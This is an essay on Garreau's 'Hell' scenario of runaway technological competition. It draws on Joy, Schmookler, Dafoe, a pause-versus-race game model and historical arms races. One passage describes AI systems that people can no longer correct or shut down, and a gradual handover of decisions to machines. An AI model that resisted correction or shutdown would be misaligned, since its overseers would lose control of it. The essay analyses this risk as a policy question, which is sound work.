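# The Hell Scenario: Runaway Technological Competition and the Loss of Human Control

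## The Hell scenario and the claim it makes

The Hell scenario is a possible future that Joel Garreau, an American reporter and editor at the *Washington Post*, described in his 2005 book *Radical Evolution*. In it, technologies keep accelerating and end up in rival or malicious hands, and humanity meets a catastrophe that nobody can prevent. Garreau also described two other futures, Heaven and Prevail. He was writing mostly about biology, robots and very small machines, but the question of whether anyone can slow a dangerous technology down while others press ahead now comes up most often in arguments about artificial intelligence.

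### The Curve and the three futures

Garreau's *Radical Evolution* is more about human nature than engineering. In its prologue, *The Future of Human Nature*, he argues that people have for millennia aimed their technologies outward, at weather, food and distance, and have now begun to aim them inward, at their own minds, bodies and offspring. He calls the technologies responsible GRIN, for genetic, robotic, information and nano (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules). His examples include mice that scientists at the University of Pennsylvania genetically modified to grow enormous muscles, and a prototype exoskeleton in which a soldier could carry 180 pounds as if it were 4.4. He says that an advance in one of the four fields speeds up the rest.

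Together they produce what Garreau calls the Curve, an exponential growth in technological power, which means that power multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. The standard example is the version of Moore's Law in which the power of information technology doubles every eighteen months. Bradley (2007), in *Odysseans of the Twenty-First Century*, reports Garreau's count of nearly thirty doublings so far, and thirty doublings multiply the starting value by about a billion. The past becomes a poor guide to the future on such a curve. Some of the people Garreau interviewed held that the last twenty years could help predict the next eight at most, and the last fifty the next fourteen. Governments and courts learn from experience, so the Curve would leave them less and less time to learn.

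Bradley, a biologist, argues that objective data for exponential growth exist only for information technology. He expects genetic and cellular techniques to develop through a slow accumulation of small changes, and he thinks Garreau would have heard the same from working laboratory scientists if he had interviewed more of them. This is a good objection to the book's general picture, but it weakens the Hell scenario less, because that scenario could come about if just one dangerous field advanced too fast for the people meant to oversee it.

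Garreau's three scenarios differ on where the Curve leads. In Heaven, something far grander replaces present-day humanity within two generations. Its main spokesman is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with their machines and perhaps escape death. In Hell, humanity comes to a catastrophic end in "the next 25 years or so", or by around 2030, counting from 2005. Its spokesman is Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The spokesman for Prevail is Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist who gave virtual reality its name. In the chapter called *Prevail*, Lanier agrees with Joy that the Curve could bring mortal dangers but denies that it has a fixed destination. He expects people to bend technology to their purposes in fits and starts, as they have before.

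Garreau leans towards Prevail, though he says he tries to report the scenarios without advocating any of them. He uses them as corporate and military planners do, to expose hidden assumptions rather than to forecast, and the 25-year figure is not based on a calculation. He warns against assigning the scenarios probabilities and then ignoring the ones that look unlikely.

### Joy's diagnosis

Most of the argument in the Hell scenario predates Garreau's book. It comes from *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a long essay that *Wired* published in April 2000, when Joy was Sun's chief scientist. Joy traces his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He came to believe that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics pose a different kind of threat from the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century.

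The main difference is self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered virus or a robot that can build copies of itself can multiply after its release, so the damage from one accident or malicious act can keep growing. Joy had spent much of his career on computer networks, where runaway copying can take down a service. He feared that the same process in the physical world could damage the biosphere.

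The other difference is scarcity. Building a nuclear weapon required, at least for a time, rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large-scale activity. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and individuals. Once people have copied that knowledge, a government can't lock it up as it can uranium.

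"Knowledge alone" is the weakest phrase in the essay. Joy offers little argument for it and says little about the laboratory skill and equipment that a would-be attacker might still lack. His timetable for nanotechnology was also wrong. He thought a breakthrough to assemblers, machines that would build objects molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years, but none had come by the end of 2020.

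Joy's account of competition does not depend on assemblers. Corporations are developing the new technologies for profit, under what he called the "competitive pressures" of global capitalism, whereas governments developed the weapons of the twentieth century, largely in their own laboratories. He feared that an arms race would follow, and he called this perhaps the greatest risk, because such a race is very hard to end once it has begun. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, were racing to beat Hitler. Joy thought the new race would need no such enemy, because habit, desire, the economic system and a competitive need to know would drive it. He also noted that the physicists carried on after Germany surrendered, when their original reason had gone, and he attributed this mainly to momentum, since the first test was close.

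Unlike a military race, a commercial one cannot end with a treaty or a surrender. It is also harder to police, because the same research may lead to a medicine or a weapon and an inspector cannot easily tell which. Joy still thought there was time to change course, and he proposed relinquishment, which meant deliberately abandoning the most dangerous lines of research.

The essay therefore contains two independent arguments, since a lone attacker with the right knowledge needs no rival to spur him on, and two governments can race each other into an accident without any lone attacker.

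### What Garreau says about competition

In runaway competition, each party keeps advancing a technology because the others do, though all of them might prefer to slow down. Garreau writes less about this than one might expect, given that people now cite his scenario in discussions of technological races.

His fullest discussion of rivalry concerns individuals. In *The Future of Human Nature*, he writes that enhanced people are easiest to see where competition is keenest, and he turns first to athletes and then to soldiers. He also imagines a law student of the near future whose classmates have bought total recall and can go a week without sleep. They call her a "Natural", their word for someone who could have the same enhancements but chooses not to. In this small-scale version of runaway competition, nobody forces her to change, but she has to compete with people who did, and she can't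 keep up with their conversation.

The evidence on rivalry between larger groups is thinner. Garreau gives warning signs that the world is entering each scenario. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2005 review of the book, in Scientific American's *The Future of Humankind*, quotes one of the signs for Hell, that "almost unimaginably bad things are happening", destroying large parts of the human race or the biosphere at an accelerating pace. *A Summary of Radical Evolution by Joel Garreau Essay* (2019), a student essay posted on a blog, gives a longer version and cites page 184. This version adds that technologies continue to accelerate while nations, continents, tribes or movements manoeuvre against each other in a hostile world. Bostrom's quotation stops before the part about rivalry, so that part rests on the student's transcription and its exact wording may not be reliable. Even if the wording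 is accurate, it describes rivalry alongside the disaster without making it the cause.

Elsewhere Garreau attributes the danger to the kind of people who might obtain the technology. *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present* (Thompson, 2007) quotes page 73 of his book on technology "getting into the hands of psychopaths", and Garreau's later summary of the scenario refers to madmen and fools. This version does not require competition, because one malicious or careless person with enough power could cause the disaster. The obvious remedy is to keep that power away from such people. In the version with competing nations, everyone may be sane and well-meaning but lack a way to stop together. A policy that addresses one of these problems may do nothing about the other.

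Garreau comes closest to a causal claim about competing regions in *Prevail*. He lists successful resistance to technologies people see as harmful among the signs of that happier future, but resistance does not count if it only shifts the Curve from one part of the globe to another, such as from North America to Asia. This condition rests on the assumption that when one region stops, another is ready to carry on.

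Bostrom also complained more generally that Garreau had not delineated his scenarios very carefully. He could not tell whether Garreau meant all of them as separate possibilities. The Hell chapter mixed different kinds of worries. Joy feared direct threats to human survival such as bioterrorism, while Leon Kass, then chairman of President Bush's Council on Bioethics, feared that the pursuit of technological mastery would quietly undermine human dignity. Bradley finds a further worry in the same scenario, the political theorist Francis Fukuyama's concern that altering human nature would endanger liberal democracy. Bostrom's criticism is fair, and it matters for testing the scenario. A society could lose its sense of human dignity through millions of private purchases, without war or catastrophe, and evidence about arms races would be no help in detecting that loss. The claim about competition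 is therefore testable only if it is limited to catastrophe.

Garreau himself pointed to another weakness, technological determinism, which is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. He attributes this view to both Kurzweil and Joy. In the prologue, he remarks that Heaven and Hell tend towards the same story line, in which revolutionary change arrives and there is little anyone can do about it. The label fits Joy badly, since he thought people could still choose to stop. But critics also found determinism in his argument. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) blame tunnel vision for making a technology-driven future look unavoidable. Runaway competition is easily confused with determinism, but it attributes events to people responding to incentives, which they could in principle change by agreement, rather than to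 the technology itself.

### Two meanings of "losing control"

Writers on this subject often say that humanity is losing control without saying of what. There are two possibilities, and both appear in Joy.

Losing control over progress means that no person, government or workable coalition can slow, stop or redirect a technology's development. Joy describes this when he writes that we are entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes".

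Loss of control over AI means that people can no longer correct or shut down particular AI systems. Joy discusses it through a passage he found in Kurzweil's work. He was disturbed to discover that Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, had written it. In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines make better ones, not because the machines rebel. Society then becomes too complex for humans to run. People could still switch the machines off, but doing so would amount to suicide.

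Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose five companies build ever more powerful AI systems, all of which obey their owners and shut down on command. If none of the companies will pause while the others continue, and no government can make them, then no one controls progress, even though every system remains under control. The nuclear arms race was somewhat similar, since governments commanded their own weapons but still failed to agree to end the build-up. By contrast, a single world authority with no competitors would control progress, since it could halt AI research tomorrow, but it might already have built a system that it does not understand and cannot switch off.

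Losing the ability to stop the industry and losing control of an AI system could each lead to the other. A company under too much competitive pressure to pause may release a system it has not learned to control. A system that nobody can correct might speed up research beyond anyone's ability to stop it. These are empirical claims that need evidence. A successful shutdown test at one laboratory would not show whether the industry could stop, and a treaty that slowed the industry would not make any existing system safer to switch off.

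### The claim in four steps

Neither Garreau nor Joy sets out the route from competition to catastrophe as a chain. Put together from what both of them say, it runs like this:

1. Rivals cannot stop alone. Each expects that if it pauses, the others will continue and gain an advantage.
2. They trade safety for speed. Testing and caution take time, and a party that fears coming second cuts them back.
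3. Dangerous capability spreads, from the few organisations that first develop it to many companies, armed groups and individuals.
4. Control passes from humans, either because nobody can halt the technology's development or because people can no longer correct the systems they have built.

The steps support one another, but none strictly depends on the others. A race could end in an accident at one government laboratory before any capability had spread, and a capability could spread because a university team with no competitors published its methods. Refuting one step therefore rules out only some of the routes to catastrophe.

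The plainest evidence that rivals can stop alone would be a party that gave up a technology first and either lost little by it or found that others followed. Joy supplies a possible example in the American decision to abandon biological weapons without preconditions. He explains it by self-interest, since the weapons took enormous effort to create but would then be easy for hostile states or terrorist groups to copy. Garreau's warning signs for Prevail, such as researchers voluntarily dropping topics they consider too dangerous, would also be evidence. This step of the argument would fail for a different reason if the rivals had no wish to slow down. They would still race, but because they wanted to, not because they lacked an agreement that let them stop.

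The second step assumes a safety-speed trade-off, meaning that taking care to prevent accidents slows work down or reduces performance. Where careful work also makes a better product, or customers leave a company after an accident, caution may be a competitive advantage. The step would also be false if a leader far enough ahead used part of its lead to improve safety. Confirming the step would require evidence that organisations take less care when a rival draws close than when they feel secure. Carelessness alone is weak evidence, because a monopolist can also be careless.

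Published knowledge will not put a dangerous use of a technology within many people's reach if that use still requires rare materials, expensive equipment or skills that take years of practice. In that case, Joy's contrast with nuclear weapons fails. His argument about the spread of capability would also be much weaker if defences spread as fast as the means of attack.

The last step is false if people keep control of both technological progress and AI systems. They control progress if some workable coalition could slow development. Parties who cannot stop alone may still be able to stop together, so the first step does not establish the fourth, even if it is entirely true. Controlling AI systems requires that operators can shut them down and that governments, hospitals and armies can keep working afterwards, so a successful shutdown in a test is not enough.

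## Why rivals find it hard to stop alone

Joy listed motives that might drive a technological race, but he did not explain why a competitor who had lost those motives would still have to keep competing. One explanation predates his essay and comes from a writer who was thinking more about power and war than about machines.

### The Parable of the Tribes

In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Schmookler (1984) tries to explain why civilisation has so often developed in ways that harm the people living in it. He imagines several tribes within reach of one another. If all choose peace, all can live in peace. Then one tribe sets out to conquer the others and is strong enough to do so.

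Four things can happen to the neighbours of an aggressive tribe. The aggressor may kill them and take their land. It may conquer them and remake their society to serve its own. They may flee to a remote place that nobody else wants, leaving their territory to the aggressor. Or they may stay and defend themselves, which means becoming as powerful as the aggressor and copying much of what made it powerful. In every case the aggressor's way of life spreads and the peaceful one loses ground. Schmookler concludes that "no one is free to choose peace", but any one tribe can force all the others to pursue power.

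This result comes about through selection, so nobody has to intend it. Schmookler compares the tribes with moths that grew darker over generations under pressure from predators. Unlike the moths, people know what is happening to them and can arm themselves before anyone attacks. The parable therefore doesn't require constant war, since the prospect of an attack may be enough.

Later in the book, Schmookler argues that flight "can only buy time", because civilised societies, as they grow more powerful, extend their reach to the places where people have taken refuge. He is more cautious about conquest. Wars among Europe's industrial powers and the Soviet Union's domination of its European satellites had only a limited effect on the culture of the defeated. Schmookler expects conquest to transform a society mainly when the victor won because its culture was much better at generating power. This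 limits the theory considerably, because if two rivals already resemble each other, one can defeat the other without much changing in how either lives.

The parable also leaves out alliances. Several peaceful tribes might together be too strong to attack, but they would have to organise for war, so they would escape only part of the problem. Schmookler attributes the whole process to anarchy, by which he means the absence of any authority above the competing societies rather than disorder within them. In *Better Human Story 5*, Schmookler (2017) proposes a more ambitious remedy than alliances, which is to reduce and eventually eliminate that anarchy so that a society could be weak and still be secure.

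### From tribes to technologies

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe published a theory he called military-economic adaptationism, which applies similar reasoning to technology. He was an academic then and has since become director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which competes with other AI developers. He restated the theory in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.

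Dafoe thinks people lump several different claims together as technological determinism. One is what he calls technological politics, in which groups build their aims into physical things. The planners of the straight Parisian boulevards, for example, wanted cavalry to reach riots quickly. Another is technological momentum, the tendency of a system to persist because people have invested so much in it, as American cities have in roads and suburbs designed around the car. Other writers emphasise unintended consequences, with society drifting from one surprise to the next. None of these explains very well why a society would take up a technology that most of its members dislike and have not yet invested in.

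Military-economic adaptationism is meant to explain why rivals find it hard to stop alone. People can choose a technology or a way of living locally, but they need resources to sustain it and more to spread it. They therefore have to compete economically, and may eventually have to compete militarily too. When one group gains an advantage from a new technology, the others come under pressure to adopt it, because if they refuse they risk losing their resources to the group that has it. Historians of technology had argued that a new technology merely gives people an option, but Dafoe replies that competition then forces them to take it.

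He points to agriculture as a long trend that was not good for everyone. The evidence suggests that the median person's health and welfare fell between the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Farming spread anyway, which adaptationism could explain if farming societies supported more people, and therefore more soldiers, than their neighbours.

The theory should hold best over long periods and across whole societies, when rivalry is intense, the technology gives its users a real advantage, and nobody can shelter from those who adopt it. Dafoe takes one example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain kept a patchwork of local electricity systems, which Hughes thought suited its ideas about local democracy, until wartime made the cost too high and the country moved towards a national grid. Dafoe's main case is Japan, which gave up firearms and kept to that choice until American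 steamships arrived in 1853. Both countries kept the arrangement they preferred for a long time before outside pressure ended it, so the effects the theory predicts may take generations to appear.

*Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, describes Bostrom's conjecture that humanity will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease". The conjecture does not specify when or in what order these capabilities will arrive. It also leaves open whether efforts will cease, which is the question in dispute, so citing it to prove that a pause is impossible assumes the answer.

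The conjecture supports inevitability only if there is a separate reason to expect that efforts will continue. Bostrom (2009) gives a version of such a reason in *The Future of Humanity*, arguing that when one country or culture adopted policies that stopped growth in the past, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. He thinks a singleton, a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level, could avoid this because it would have no outside competitor, though it might increase some risks.

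Research is less likely to stop as it gets cheaper. Dafoe observes that some of the mathematical ideas behind modern AI existed long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing became cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, somebody was likely to find the breakthroughs. A handful of laboratories might agree to stop while the research is expensive, but such an agreement would not end research that thousands of people can afford to continue.

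### The race as a game

A simple game clarifies what each side needs to believe before it will stop. Two rivals, A and B, each choose once whether to pause or race. The payoffs are illustrative, with A's listed first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, so racing is A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise without either side being malicious or mistaken. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking its promise even if the other keeps its own.

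Suppose now that racing is dangerous. Whenever at least one side races, there is a chance *d* of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. Every payoff that involves racing then shrinks by a factor of 1 − *d*. Racing alone is worth 4(1 − *d*), which is less than 3 once *d* is above 0.25. At *d* = 0.3 the payoffs are:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0.7, 2.8 |
| **A races** | 2.8, 0.7 | 1.4, 1.4 |

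Mutual pausing is now stable, since a side that broke away would get 2.8 instead of 3. But mutual racing is also stable. If B is racing, A gets 1.4 by racing too and 0.7 by pausing. The danger reduces both payoffs by the same proportion, so racing remains A's better response at any level of danger short of certainty. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will stop if it is sure enough that the other will.

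If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 2.8*p* + 1.4(1 − *p*). Pausing is better only if *p* is above 7/9, or about 78 per cent. For other levels of danger *d*, the threshold is (1 − *d*)/(3*d*), or 50 per cent when *d* is 0.4 and 33 per cent when *d* is 0.5. Greater danger makes a pause easier to achieve, but even when racing has a 50 per cent chance of ruining both sides, A will race if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will.

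Each side also acts on its own estimate of the danger, which may be wrong. Suppose A puts *d* at 0.3 and B puts it at 0.1. B thinks racing alone is worth 3.6, so B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, A will race too, because racing is then worth 1.4 to A and stopping only 0.7. One optimist is enough to start the race, much as one aggressor is enough in Schmookler's parable. Even if B is not an optimist, A will race if it thinks there is more than a 22 per cent chance that B is one. Evidence of danger therefore has to convince both sides, and each has to know that the other is convinced. They also need a way to verify that a pause is real.

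These results assume that A's pause does nothing for safety if B races anyway. That is reasonable if the danger comes from the technology existing at all. But each project might instead add its own separate chance *d* of catastrophe, which would weaken the excuse that "if we don't, someone else will." When B races, A would then get 1 − *d* by pausing and 2(1 − *d*)² by racing, so pausing would be better if *d* were above one half. At *d* = 0.3, A would still race, because racing would give it 0.98 and pausing 0.7.

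The payoff for coming second matters just as much. Suppose that, in the first table, a side that paused could copy its rival's results cheaply and get 2.5 instead of 1. A would then do better to wait while B raced. The technology would still arrive, but only one side would be racing. Rivals who face each other repeatedly can also punish one another for breaking an agreement, provided that losing one round does not eliminate either of them.

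### Society as a brake

In their reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid blamed tunnel vision for making the future look unavoidable. They would object to treating the payoffs as fixed. They argue that technology and society shape each other, so consumers, courts, governments and professional bodies can change what a technology is worth to the people developing it.

Brown and Duguid's main historical example is nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would heat and light every home and that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power the family car. As late as 1974, experts forecast some 4,000 American nuclear power stations by the end of the century. There were about 100 when Brown and Duguid wrote. Langer's forecast had included none of the technical problems, costs, protests and regulation that intervened.

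Genetically modified food is a better test, since that technology worked. In the late 1990s both its supporters and its opponents thought its spread was inevitable. European campaigners then created legal and political obstacles, protesters in India attacked companies selling the seeds, and consumers rejected the products. In the terms of the game, this hostility made racing much less profitable. Monsanto suspended research on sterile seeds. Aventis CropScience had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a genetically engineered maize, and faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars after the maize contaminated other crops.

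This is strong evidence against the idea that technology follows a path of its own. It is weaker evidence against Dafoe's theory, because a country that rejects modified maize gives up very little. It may pay somewhat more for food, but no rival can conquer it as a result. Brown and Duguid's nuclear example also provides some evidence for Dafoe's theory. They say that many countries adopted nuclear power primarily because others had, and they attribute this to envy. Adaptationism predicts this kind of imitation, whatever the motive.

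Some of their confidence came from a judgement about AI that is now out of date. They wrote in 2001 that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the linguistic competence and common sense of a five-year-old. They had rightly warned against extrapolating from rapid progress, but extrapolating from a lack of progress proved no more reliable.

Brown and Duguid's more durable argument concerns institutions. Organisations and communities often delay change, and Brown and Duguid think delay can be useful when speed is part of the problem. They describe the burst of institution-building in the United States in the early twentieth century, which included anti-trust legislation, and the new national and international bodies that followed the atomic bomb. They wanted the same inventiveness again and denied that they were encouraging complacency. A determinist can accept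 all of this and still point out that a national regulator slows only its own country, which may give a rival the lead. The disagreement is then about whether rivals can build institutions that cover all of them.

### How strong the pressure is

Selection only works if the pressure is strong enough, and it often seems weak. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and that fear of a French invasion hardly affects its housing policy. Dafoe accepted that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era. He thinks it still matters, because the claim that a country is falling behind an adversary can push governments into domestic reform.

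Research on states gives Dafoe's mechanism some support. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. In their account, the structure of the international system affects how much states compete, and competition affects how willing leaders are to speed up adoption. This also means that the pressure changes over time with the distribution of power, so their account is not enough to support a theory of steady, unstoppable pressure.

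Even under pressure, organisations may fail to respond. According to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), leading militaries often struggle with innovations that would disrupt how they are organised, because it is hard to argue for change inside a bureaucracy that believes it is already ahead. Imitation, the fourth outcome in Schmookler's parable, is therefore slower and less certain than he suggests. A determinist could answer that a military which fails to adapt will eventually lose to one that does, but this is true only if the two go on to compete seriously.

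*Introduction*, an essay on varieties of evolutionary theory, warns that accounts of this kind overstate the pressure on human groups and underestimate their ability to innovate without it. They also risk tautology, because they assume that whatever survived was better adapted. If the only evidence that a technology was advantageous is that it spread, its spread cannot confirm the theory. A fair test would measure the advantage first and then check whether rivals adopted the technology, especially those that had said they did not want it.

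Dafoe's first reply to critics who find little trace of competition in the historical record is about scale. Historians who study particular inventions closely find people with ideas, quarrels and dead ends, and conclude that choices matter, while scholars who look at centuries find regular trends. Both may be right about what they study. By Dafoe's analogy, someone who studies ripples would be wrong to dismiss the Moon's effect on the tides merely because nobody had yet worked out how the Moon pulls on the sea.

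Dafoe's second reply is that people anticipate competition, so it can shape their decisions without a war or bankruptcy. An aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for the aeroplane to crash, and a government can likewise reform before anyone invades. This is plausible, and Schmookler makes the same point about his moths, but it makes the theory harder to test. Dafoe concedes that one could attribute the same behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to see whether the behaviour changed when the threat did.

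### Whether anyone was ever in control

In *La Technique* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul doubted that people ever had the control that the Hell scenario usually describes them losing. By technique he meant the pursuit of the most efficient method in every area of life, of which machines are only one part. As Dafoe summarises him, people do choose, but the demands of their situation coerce them, and the answer always comes from technique. Hanks and Hanks, in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, distinguish Ellul's thesis that technology is autonomous from his thesis that it is deterministic. The distinction is useful here because a technology could transform society even if a government had directed every stage of its development.

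The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* recounts two early criticisms of Ellul. Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, thought his notion of technique too broad. The radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt attributed Ellul's pessimism to a diet of "printed paper", whereas he himself had grown up among wood shavings and metal filings. Piel's objection is the better one, because if every efficient method counts as technique, almost any change in modern life will look like a further advance of technique.

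Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, treats the idea of technology out of control as a puzzle in political thought. He complains that book after book shows that some technology could do great good or great harm, then leaves the choice to mankind. He thinks more data would not solve the problem, because "what we lack is our bearings". His complaint applies to much of the writing about technological races, in which "humanity" is supposed to choose although no body exists that could choose on its behalf.

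Winner also describes reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to match the technical means available, as Mars Hill Audio explains. For example, a school might come to value whatever its tests can measure. This process doesn't require a rival, so ending competition would not necessarily stop it. A singleton could halt an arms race, but its officials might still come to want whatever their systems were good at providing.

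If Ellul and Winner are right, people never had more than partial control over technological progress, and the Hell scenario is better understood as a failure to gain control in time. This claim is less dramatic but more worrying, because earlier societies survived without steering technology when few of their mistakes could have destroyed everyone. Their survival is weak evidence that we could safely do the same with technologies capable of destroying everyone.

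Dafoe is a milder determinist, since he attributes the pattern to competition among people, not to technology itself. His critics reply that talk of inevitability is still harmful because it makes citizens feel they have no choice and gives developers an excuse. Dafoe answers that anyone trying to change history needs to understand accurately where effort will make a difference and where the system will counteract it.

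The assurance game gives the critics a stronger argument than either side makes in that exchange. When advisers tell a government that the other side will never stop, the government lowers its estimate of *p*, and if the estimate falls below the threshold, it is right to race. Its rival sees it racing and draws the same conclusion. Brown and Duguid observed that a warning of disaster can prevent the disaster by alerting people. A prediction that nobody will stop can instead help make itself true, by persuading rivals who would have paused together not to try.

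## What earlier technological rivalries show

Competitors find it hard to tell at the time whether a rival would have stopped, but historians can sometimes find out later. They know, for example, what Germany was doing about an atomic bomb in 1942 and roughly how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961. In both cases the Americans who raced had badly overestimated the other side. In other cases, scientists or governments held back from something they could have done, although some gave up less than it first appears.

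### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, the physicist who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence about their work and assumed that German physicists knew whatever his own team knew. He was right, but they thought the job harder and riskier than the Americans did.

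Hitler decided against a crash programme that same month, as Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl recount in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). His armaments chief and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the labour and raw materials for other weapons. The Americans moved from research to production at about the time of Hitler's decision. Belfield and Ruhl think the American scientists were still right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew.

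That justification weakened over the next two years. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but the Americans did not accept what little the British told them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1944 that the evidence was indirect and negative, and that he could not treat the question as settled while definite possibilities remained. This was understandable in wartime, but hardly any evidence short of a German surrender could have met his standard. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the team that followed Allied troops into German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves seems not to have accepted this until the following spring.

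Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, did quit the project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944 because he saw no purpose in being there without a German bomb to deter. *Rotblat Account* also explains why colleagues who shared his original motive stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should end but feared for their careers. Joy attributed the scientists' persistence to momentum. Rotblat's list is more useful because it identifies the specific motives behind that momentum, none of which involves a competitor.

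His departure had little chance of influencing anyone. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that he not discuss his reasons, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. Colleagues who would have left if others were leaving had no way to learn his real reasons.

The project's leaders also had other purposes. Rotblat recalls Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets. In a memorandum of April 1945, which IEER's *Always the Target* reproduces, Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Germany was nearly beaten by then, so he may have been revising the history in hindsight. An article in CERN Courier notes that people at Los Alamos commonly knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, yet few of them questioned the work. By the end of 1944 the United States could have stopped alone without losing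 a race to either enemy. The Soviet Union was a later worry, and Belfield and Ruhl argue that it could not have built its own bomb so quickly without stealing secrets from the American project. If they are right, the American effort to beat an imaginary rival helped the Soviet Union become a nuclear rival sooner.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a growing Soviet lead that might let Moscow blackmail the West or even strike first.

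Nobody in Washington could see enough of the Soviet Union to check forecasts of its missile force. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, compares the forecasts in an official 1960 estimate. The Air Force expected 35 Soviet ICBMs by the middle of that year and about 200 by mid-1961. The Army and Navy expected only a few by the first date and about 50 by the second, and the CIA's forecasts fell in between. The agencies had little evidence for any of these figures apart from some test flights and rough guesses about factory capacity. The Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet force, since it would get much of the money for an American response, and Bird and Bird are not surprised that its forecast was the highest.

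Satellite photographs settled the argument over Soviet missile strength. The first fully successful American reconnaissance satellite flew in August 1960 and brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate, later published by the U.S. Department of State as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the figure for Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented, putting the number at about 50.

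Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser of the period, who recalled that the 1961 estimate found "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs against about forty American ones. The estimate was less certain than he remembered. It treated Plesetsk, the site he named, as a probable base with perhaps two launchers and perhaps four or more, and it did not contain his figure. Ellsberg was apparently right about the missiles, however, because the U.S. Department of State's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), a later intelligence estimate, reported that the Soviet Union had deployed its first-generation ICBM on only four launchers at one complex. All of these figures except the Air Force's put America ahead, and Bird and Bird think it had probably been ahead since 1959.

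Khrushchev knew he was bluffing. American analysts thought that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while they developed a better one. The Soviet Union was therefore a real rival, but it was building missiles more slowly than it claimed. The 1961 estimate predicted 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, and in October 1963 the analysts counted 105 to 120. In the meantime, the Soviet successes of 1957 had prompted the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, so by looking strong Khrushchev had caused his opponent to arm faster.

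The American government could have waited for better evidence, and it sometimes limited the evidence it could collect. President Eisenhower suspended U-2 flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet complaints. Belfield and Ruhl blame the American sprint for hastening the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. They are partly right, but the second-generation Soviet missiles arrived within a few years, so better intelligence would probably have only delayed this.

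The services' estimates also suggest that rivalry among American organisations caused some of what people usually attribute to rivalry with the Soviet Union. Similar doubts arose during the Cold War. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes three studies that grew out of concern that the action-reaction model, in which each side arms because the other does, had contributed to deeply flawed American policy.

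### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Joy's example of a country giving up a weapon on its own was the United States, which abandoned biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014) describes the sequence in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The United States announced the end of its offensive programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. Britain then proposed a treaty banning the weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first, but changed its position in 1971 and signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention in 1972.

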